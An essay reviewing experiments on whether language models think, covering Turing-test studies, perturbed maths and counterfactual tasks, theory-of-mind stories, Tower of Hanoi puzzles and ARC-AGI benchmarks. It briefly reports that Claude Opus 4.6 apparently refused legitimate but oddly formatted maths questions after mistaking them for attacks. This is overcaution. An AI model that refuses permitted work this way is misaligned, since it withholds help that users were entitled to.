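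Makers of much simpler chatbots have used the same technique. In 2014, the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

Jones and Bergen deny that style alone could explain the passes. Each game sets the machine against a real person, so to pass it has to seem more human than its opponent about half the time. But this doesn't show what interrogators judge by, and if they judge by style, a machine can win by style. Jones and Bergen allow that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played slangy 19-year-olds. The study had no control such as a version of ELIZA with the same slang, so its results can't show how much the slang contributed by itself.

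The models' failures with the minimal prompt may reveal more about thinking than their passes do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news article about the study, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take. The minimal prompt required them to work this out from a description of the game, which is a reasoning problem.

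Wellyanto and colleagues made imitation harder by requiring impersonators to imitate a specific person. In their personal imitation game, an interrogator chats with a friend and someone pretending to be that friend, and tries to tell them apart. Thirty people, in groups of three who knew each other well, played 30 rounds. The interrogators were right in 17, which is not distinguishable from guessing. All the impersonators could think, but only 13 succeeded, so skill at impersonation is a poor guide to whether someone is thinking.

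The researchers then built a machine to impersonate the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, access to ten years of his messages, a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, his friends chose the machine over another friend who was imitating him. When the machine played against the lead author, they chose him in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

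The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The machine overused the author's emojis and catchphrases and ignored an insult that he would have answered. It also missed the significance of New Orleans, where the author and one of the friends had been to a bachelor party. One participant thought that it was trying to sound like the author "instead of participating in the actual story". The prompt, which told the machine to stay on topic, may explain some of this. But the friends noticed the difference between reproducing someone's style and following what a conversation is about, which strangers making small talk would have been much less likely to notice.

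### Questions that only a human could answer

The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that a well-prepared interrogator could identify any machine that had not lived a human life. He proposed testing for unconscious associations. For example, people recognise the word "butter" slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure many such effects in a group of people the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and choose the one whose results were closer to the group's average as the human.

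Questions that don't require timing the answers would also work. French suggested asking the witnesses to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Nobody has learned answers to these questions, but people's ratings would show a pattern, because a lifetime of hearing and using words has given them similar associations. French thought a machine could match the pattern only if it had experienced the world as people do.

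An intelligent being without human experience would fail such a test too. French compared the imitation game to a test devised on an island where the only flying things are seagulls. The islanders decide that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes this test can fly, but aeroplanes fail it because they don't fly like seagulls. French concluded that the imitation game likewise tests for human intelligence, including its cultural background, and not for intelligence in general.

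LLMs give some reason to doubt French's premise about experience, because people's associations leave traces in what they write, and LLMs are trained on an enormous amount of that writing. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because the training data contain so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But people describe those experiences, whereas French was interested in associations they don't know they have. The interrogators had no survey results to compare answers with, so the experiment didn't test his prediction.

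An LLM that answered French's questions like a person would show that it has human associations, but association is one of the things a test for thinking is supposed to rule out. French's questions would therefore make the imitation game much harder to pass, but passing it would not be much better evidence of thought.

### What a pass is worth

A pass is still some evidence. If both witnesses were people, each would win half the games on average, while ELIZA won 23% of its five-minute games. A single win therefore multiplies the odds that a witness is a person rather than ELIZA by 0.50 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.2. Over a hundred games, the difference is unmistakable. GPT-4.5 can't have been relying on tricks as simple as ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation also rules out a complete table of replies for conversations as long as the 15-minute ones.

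But ELIZA is easy to beat. Nobody knows how often a network that relied on thousands of shallow shortcuts would win. If such a network could win half its games when the interrogator only makes small talk, a pass would be no evidence of thought.

A more demanding interrogator would make a pass more informative, but few interrogators in these experiments were as determined to expose the machine as the one Dennett had in mind. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts, or letting people practise with feedback. Familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to be enough, since people who used chatbots often or knew more about LLMs were not consistently better at spotting them.

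One advantage of conversation over a fixed set of test questions is that the interrogator makes up the questions on the spot, so contamination is much less of a worry. Jones and Bergen therefore treat the game as one kind of evidence among others, and they think it now measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

### Taking a machine to be intelligent

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks that whether an LLM passes a conversation test depends on the judge. Credulous judges have a friendly conversation and take fluent replies at face value, while incredulous judges are experts who probe for whatever the system lacks. He holds that LLMs pass with credulous judges but fail with incredulous ones, because they lack many of the features that intelligence requires, such as acting on their own initiative and caring whether what they say is true. He adds that LLMs are improving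 so quickly that they may already have some of these features.

Rapaport's main claim is that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He reads Turing's test as a description of how people would react to a machine that seemed intelligent, and compares it to a cooking contest, where the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food. Unlike Block, he thinks how a machine produces its replies doesn't affect the verdict, because the judge sees only the replies. He describes a conversation in which a user pretended to be Hamlet and ELIZA repeated one of its earlier remarks. By chance, the remark fitted what the user had just said and gave him a new idea about the play. The user was impressed, but Rapaport thinks we learn more from this about the user than about ELIZA.

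Rapaport is surely right that people's reactions matter in practice. People who think a chatbot is intelligent are likely to trust what it says, whether or not it is thinking, and he urges users to be more sceptical. But his position is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a machine thinks. He says that credulous judges are too quick to pass LLMs, which implies that the judges can be mistaken about something. He could answer that they are mistaken only about how far to trust the machine. But he presents his list of missing features as requirements for intelligence, and a machine either has those features or lacks them, whatever its judges believe.

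## Experiments that alter familiar problems

In the early 1900s, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired teacher Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans arithmetic, and a commission of experts found no sign of fraud. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time. He found that Hans was nearly always right when his questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. Without realising it, questioners tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them relax.

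In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell presents the horse Clever Hans as a cautionary tale for people who test AI. Oskar Pfungst kept the sum the same, changed whether the questioner knew the answer, and compared the results. The change should matter only to a pattern matcher, because a thinker would work from the sum. Machine-learning researchers call a cue like the questioner's posture a shortcut.

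Altering a familiar problem works as a test only if the experimenter can guess what the shortcut is. The change must also leave in place whatever a thinker would need to solve the problem. Blinkers kept the horse Clever Hans from seeing his questioner, but if he had been reading numbers off a card, they might have kept him from seeing the card too.

### One problem changed three ways

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. An experimenter could change this problem in three ways.

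| Version | Right answer | Telltale wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers: 31 on Friday, 47 on Saturday | 140 | 190 |
| Irrelevant clause: five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 | 185 |
| Changed rule: all numbers are in base 9 | 212 | 190 |

An answer of 190 to the first version would suggest that the machine had memorised the original. An answer of 140 rules out verbatim recall but little else, because the machine could have learned a template for this kind of problem and put in the new numbers.

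The second version tests for a rule of thumb that works on most school problems, which is to use every number and subtract when a word like "smaller" appears. Following this rule gives 185. A machine that answers 190 isn't following it, though it might be following a better one, such as ignoring remarks about size.

In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. The units, 4 + 8 + 8, add up to twenty, which is two nines and two left over, so you write 2 and carry 2. With the carried 2, the next column adds up to nineteen, which is two nines and one left over, so the answer is 212. Somebody who understands carrying can adapt it to the new base, but memorised sums in base 10 don't help. An answer of 190 would show that the machine had ignored the rule, because base 9 has no digit 9. Other wrong answers are harder to interpret, since a person who understood the rule might also make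 a mistake.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made the first two changes on a large scale in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in the blanks to make 50 versions of each question. They then added clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer, including the one about small kiwis. They tested 25 models, five of which are in the table.

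| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The new numbers had little effect on the best models' scores. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) criticised the statistics behind the claim that models generally did worse. A score of 96 out of 100 has a margin of error of about four points, so o1-preview's drop could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the critics' assumptions but concede that, under them, their result is not statistically significant. They also found that 21 of the 25 models scored unusually well on the originals compared with the new versions. This may indicate contamination,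 but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 originals.

The irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy far more, and the drops are much too big to be chance. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question, without the extra clause, mostly didn't help. Added complexity alone doesn't explain the errors, since o1-preview still got 94% right when the researchers added two clauses that did matter.

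Extra length doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy either. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a control in which researchers padded the problems with filler that contained no numbers. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

Some of the errors may reflect a reasonable guess about what the question means. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer doesn't subtract the donated food. But people normally mention a condition because it matters, so a human reader might also subtract it, as o1-preview did. This doesn't excuse another of o1-preview's mistakes. Given current prices and asked for the current total, it reduced every price by 10% because the question mentioned that things had been cheaper last year.

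Results from later models make Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs probably match patterns instead of reasoning formally look too general. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the same 100 questions. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini got 0.97, compared with 0.98 on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.95, compared with 0.94. The older GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. Smaller reasoning models are still vulnerable, and *DAGGER* (2026) reports that they lost 14 to 20 percentage points when researchers added distractors to maths problems in Bengali.

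The improvement has at least two possible explanations. Training on problems with checkable answers may have taught the newer models to work out which facts matter. But Apple published the GSM-Symbolic templates in 2024, and developers may have trained later models on problems with distractors. A model could then have learned another rule of thumb for discarding a certain kind of sentence.

### Unfamiliar rules

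Changing a problem's rule instead of its wording makes such specific preparation less useful. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and at least one "counterfactual" version that required the same kind of reasoning under a different rule. In counterfactual versions, the models added numbers in base 9, read programs in an invented version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

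A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked it an easier question about the same rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number follows a given one. A model that says 20 follows 18 has apparently understood the rule, so any trouble with addition must come from applying it. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

All four models did substantially worse on the unfamiliar versions, and in arithmetic some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote valid drawing programs 99% of the time for an upright object but only 62% of the time for an upside-down one. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

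The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so training text contains more examples of them. If distance from base 10 were the only source of difficulty, base 9 should have been easier than base 16. The result suggests that the models depend partly on practice with particular cases.

But most scores on the unfamiliar versions were better than chance. Models that did well on familiar versions also tended to do well on unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that one system can both reason and recite.

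McCoy and colleagues made a similar argument in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the study in which GPT-4 decoded probable sentences much more often than improbable ones. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do best when the task, the input and the answer are all common in text. In one comparison, they asked models to decode messages in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet, a popular way to hide spoilers online, and others in which each letter had moved two places. GPT-4 did far better with 13, although the method is the same for both.

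Their 2024 follow-up tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model did much better than earlier models on the rarer versions of tasks, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. People also find it easier to decode a sentence they can partly guess, so some effect of probability is compatible with thinking, but a gap of 45 points is large.

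Several newer models cope well with familiar problems in unusual forms. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered questions from a difficult American maths contest in 13 ways, such as distorting the text or encoding it visually. Most closed models, which people can use only through the company's service, held up well. But two open models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost 47% and 53% of their accuracy on average.

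Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the closed models, with an average drop of 52%. The researchers think it misclassified strange-looking questions as attacks and refused to answer them. If so, its low score reflects its safety training more than its ability at maths. The accuracy figures alone don't distinguish a refusal from a failure to reason.

Open-ended counterfactual questions are still hard for leading models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to trace the consequences of an invented premise. GPT-5.5, one of the two best, drifted from the premise in 14.5% of cases and left gaps in the causal chain in 49.3%. These results can't be compared directly with Wu and colleagues' because a long speculative answer can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a sum.

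### Altered stories about beliefs

Psychologists' stories about false beliefs are another familiar type of problem. After reports that GPT-3.5 could solve them, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman tested it on slightly altered versions in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should think that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, or said that Sam couldn't read or had filled the bag herself. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the label.

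GPT-3.5 gave the standard story's answer even when changes to the story made that answer wrong, so a rule such as "people believe labels" explains its answers better than an ability to track beliefs. But it could also have failed with the transparent bag because it didn't realise that people can see through transparent plastic. In 2024, Jones and Bergen, who ran the three-party Turing test, and two colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations and found that models did better when the story stated that the character recognised what was inside. The models may therefore have lacked a fact about seeing rather than the whole idea of belief.

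Newer models do well at a different kind of test, in which they have to act on what an opponent will probably think. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and LLMs play a repeated game as an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's expectations, so the player had to consider how their choices would affect the employer's next choice.

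GPT-5 scored about as well as people. GPT-4.1 scored far below them, but it caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to simple and sophisticated opponents and outperformed the human players.

A memorised story can't produce that result, but a player could still do well by noticing patterns in the opponent's moves without attributing thoughts to the opponent. The games also don't test whether GPT-5 knows what Sam can see through a transparent bag, so they don't answer Ullman's original question for current models.

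### The Illusion of Thinking

A researcher can also keep the rules of a problem and change only its length. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In checker jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a row.
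- In river crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own is present.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers could make each puzzle longer without changing its rules, and a program checked every move. They compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that didn't write out a chain of thought first. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Quanta Magazine contrasted this "complete accuracy collapse" with the later olympiad medals.

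As puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen, who listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author, objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that models were running out of space for their answers and sometimes stopped deliberately to avoid writing an enormous list. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, models wrote one. He later described his paper as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged errors in it, but its main objections deserve an answer.

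Length can't be the whole explanation. The models were already failing at ten disks, where the list of moves would take about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, well within the Apple team's limit of 64,000. Writing a program is also a different task from listing the moves, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi and a model could recall one.

A better explanation for part of the collapse is that the chance of making at least one error grows with the number of moves. The researchers counted a solution as correct only if every move was right. If a player makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

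| Disks | Moves | Perfect solution at 99% per move | Perfect solution at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

A player who is equally careful throughout would still seem to collapse. This also explains why knowing the algorithm might not help, since the difficulty is in carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, though people also give up on tedious problems.

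Critics also objected, correctly, that the Apple team scored models as failing puzzles that have no solution. The river-crossing puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models' scores of zero on those versions are not evidence about their ability to reason.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong within about five moves on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The Apple researchers suggested that the models had seen few examples of larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. That would support the view that the models were matching patterns. But the Tower of Hanoi has a simple repeating solution, whereas river crossing requires looking ahead and sometimes bringing people back, so a machine that was thinking might also find the shorter puzzle harder.

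In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles. Given only solvable river crossings, a reasoning model easily handled cases with more than 100 pairs. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let it answer a few moves at a time. The rerun undermined Apple's river-crossing result and partly supported its Tower of Hanoi result.

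Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used LLMs to solve a tower of twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In each call, they gave the model the current position and a strategy and asked only for the next move. They used repeated votes to catch mistakes. The models therefore did not have to find a strategy or keep track of a long solution. The result shows that they could apply the rules reliably one step at a time, which makes accumulated errors a more plausible cause of the original collapse.

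### Correct definitions, wrong applications

When the Apple team gave models an algorithm, the models failed to carry it out. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for a similar failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), asking seven LLMs to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines. Asked to complete such a poem, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then said that it didn't when asked whether it rhymed.

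The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. When deciding whether something was an example, they had an average error score of 0.55, where 1 is no better than guessing. This is equivalent to an error rate of roughly 27% on yes-or-no questions.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow predictable patterns. Someone who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly has probably understood the concept. If a machine can misunderstand in ways that people don't, correct answers to the same questions are weaker evidence that it understands. A correct definition is particularly weak evidence because textbooks and websites repeat definitions so often.

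Students also learn definitions they can't use, and the poem partly tests sound, which a model trained on written tokens has to learn indirectly. So the result is better evidence that defining a concept and using it are separate abilities in these models than that the models had no grasp of the concepts. They did better than chance even when deciding what counted as an example.

### Taking away the instructions

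An experimenter can also remove something a thinker would need to solve a problem and see whether the machine still succeeds. Liu and Ding (2025) did this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They tested Centaur, an LLM that Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned to predict what people would do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues reported that it captured behaviour across 160 experiments, including some unlike those in its training data.

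Centaur normally receives the instructions for an experiment and then a record of what a participant did. In one experiment, for example, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding chose the four tasks on which Centaur had best predicted people's behavior, and altered the text in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the participant's choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to output J whenever a particular marker appeared. The marker came before every choice, so a model that followed the command would always answer J.

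Press accounts in SciTechDaily and Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) give the instruction in this last condition as "Please choose option A", which doesn't appear in the paper. Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that people had actually made, but SciTechDaily says that Centaur kept giving the "correct answers".

Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised psychological models on all four tasks, even when the instructions were missing or misleading. When everything but the choices was removed, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. One such cue is that people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so earlier choices help to predict later ones.

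That is a plausible explanation for much of Centaur's success. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using the instructions or something correlated with them. Liu and Ding suggest that the original text may have helped because it resembled the training data.

Ignoring the command to answer J is also weaker evidence of misunderstanding than it seems. Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict participants' choices, and the record it was given showed a participant who sometimes pressed I. A human psychologist asked to predict that participant's next choice might sensibly ignore the command too. The experiment shows that Centaur can predict behaviour without knowing the task, so its good predictions are poor evidence that it understands the task, but the experiment doesn't establish that Centaur never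 understands it.

### People also do worse with unfamiliar content

Wu and colleagues didn't test people. They suggested that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules if short of time but could adapt if they had enough. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that content affects human reasoning.

In the Wason selection task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982, Griggs and Cox gave students a version with the same logical form, about whether people drinking beer were old enough. Nearly three-quarters solved it, while none solved the abstract version.

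People also let their beliefs affect their judgement of arguments. In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. The table shows how often they said yes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 71% | 10% |

People accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions more often than good arguments for unbelievable ones. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave LLMs similar problems in 2022 and found that content affected the models' answers in much the same way.

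Children make the kiwi mistake too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 children, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. Those children could think, but they had probably learned that a school problem has an answer and that you find it by using the numbers provided.

On some tasks, people adapted better than LLMs did. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?", and then shuffled the alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. In reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled-alphabet puzzles when it could write and run code. They argued that the models had trouble with counting positions in the new alphabet, not with seeing the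 analogy.

### What kind of drop would be informative

These comparisons rule out any fixed threshold for the drop in score. A drop from near-perfect to zero on the Wason task would make a student look like a non-thinker, and a pattern matcher that had practised on the altered problems might show no drop. The pattern of errors is more informative than the size of the drop.

A machine that thinks poorly should do worse on problems that take more steps, even when their form is common, whereas one that relies on stored cases should do worse on rarer forms, even when the steps are no harder. The models did better in base 16 than in base 9, which fits the second pattern. Since people show both effects, a test has to vary difficulty and familiarity separately and compare the sizes of their effects.

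Wrong answers can help show which problem a system was solving. A person who understood the base 9 problem but added carelessly might answer 202 or 213, whereas 190 is the right answer to the familiar version. "Chocolate" is also right for the familiar version of its problem. A model that subtracts the smaller kiwis gets 185, which would be right if someone had eaten them. If most errors are of this kind, the system is probably responding to the familiar version, while scattered errors are more likely to be slips.

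Somebody who knows how to solve a problem but has lost track should improve with more time, scratch paper or a reminder of an overlooked fact. GPT-4.1 improved in this way when researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, and so did the models that were told what a character had recognised. A system that has only stored cases should improve much less, unless the help turns the problem into one it has seen. The worked examples that narrowed but didn't close GPT-4's gap in arithmetic are harder to classify, because they could have been either reminders or new cases to copy.

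Above all, a thinker's answers should change when the meaning changes in a way that matters. In the 1983 experiment, people were biased towards believable conclusions, but whether or not they believed a conclusion, they accepted it more often when it followed from the premises. Someone who judged only by believability would have had the same figures in both rows. The effect of logic is therefore the evidence of thought, even though belief also had a large effect.

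Most of the experiments above check whether answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. Golsefid also made questions unanswerable, to check whether answers change when they should. The four models recognised 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked essential information. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini caught only 7% or 8% of those with an impossible premise. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged this, although the models still objected when information was missing. GPT-4o-mini scored all these responses, including its own, so some scores may be wrong.

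An impossible premise is therefore a more revealing test of o4-mini than an irrelevant clause, which hardly affects it. But people overlook false premises too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah. Golsefid didn't give the questions to people, so it isn't clear how far 7% is below a human score.

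## Performance on problems the machine has not seen

The answer to an entirely new problem can't be in a machine's training data, so a machine that reliably solves such problems must have a method that works beyond the cases it has stored. An altered version of a familiar problem is a weaker test because the machine can still rely on the original.

A machine that solves a problem it has not seen cannot have recalled the answer, but it may have used a rule of thumb, like the one that solves any number of Maxi stories. Solving a new problem is good evidence of thought only if the method is also new to the machine.

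### Why a high score can mean little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. This depends on how well a system turns what was built into it (its priors) and its practice (its experience) into new skills. It also depends on how wide a range of tasks the system can learn and how much those tasks differ from its practice. If two players reach the same score in a video game, one after two hours and the other after 10,000, the score doesn't show how much more practice the second one needed.

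François Chollet argued that developers can make a program reach any level of skill at a task, either by writing the solution into it or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagined a program with a table that pairs situations with good actions. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action, so unlike Block's lookup table, it doesn't need an entry for every case. With enough entries it could master any video game, but it would never generalise beyond situations similar to those in its table.

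Chollet thinks we are right to be impressed by a person who plays chess well, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't assume the same about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, because the general ability was its engineers' and the program only contained what they produced with it.

The working definition of thinking doesn't require efficient learning, since a slow learner can still think. But efficient learning is evidence of thinking, because the less practice a machine has had with a kind of problem, the less likely it is to succeed without thinking.

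### A puzzle with an unstated rule

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his paper, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. An invented task in this style might have three demonstrations:

- The first grid has a closed red square outline, and the area inside it turns yellow.
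- The second has a red square outline with a gap in it, and nothing changes.
- The third has a closed blue outline in the shape of an L, and the area inside it turns yellow.

The test grid has a large green outline with a gap, which surrounds a small, closed red outline. The right answer is to colour only the inside of the red outline. The second demonstration shows that the outline must be closed, and the third shows that it needn't be red or square. The task takes no special knowledge beyond ideas such as "inside" and "outside", which people acquire very early.

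Every task has its own rule and the official test tasks are private, so recalling answers doesn't help. Blind search helps somewhat. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that LLMs without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Reasoning models do much better. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

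The tasks may have been less new to these models than they look. A developer can have a model generate similar tasks and solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, little in the real test would be unfamiliar. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anybody intended it. In one of the Foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its chain of thought. ARC tasks number the colours that way, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had learned the format, but not that it had been trained on the particular rules.

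A solver that has grasped a rule should be able to use it in closely related tasks. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes testing for this, arguing that a correct grid alone doesn't show that the solver has learned a reusable skill.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

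The score for a level depends on how many actions the machine needs:

level score = (actions by a good human player ÷ actions by the machine)²

A machine that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. This penalises trial and error but not thinking between moves, because only actions in the game count.

Very low scores on this scale are easy to misread. In a five-level game, the first level counts for only a fifteenth of the total, so a machine that finished just the first level of every game, with about 3.7 times as many actions as the human, would score 0.5%. The claim that people solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

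Scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect in about six months.

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no added tools | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

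The news site EconoTimes was still giving the same two figures for Astra in late October.

### The model or the model with its memory

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model remembers from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories so that they fit. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official set-up in July also discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and that Sol's score rose fivefold when OpenAI kept the reasoning.

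The people who build a harness sometimes do part of the model's thinking for it. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness's builders had evidently supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others.

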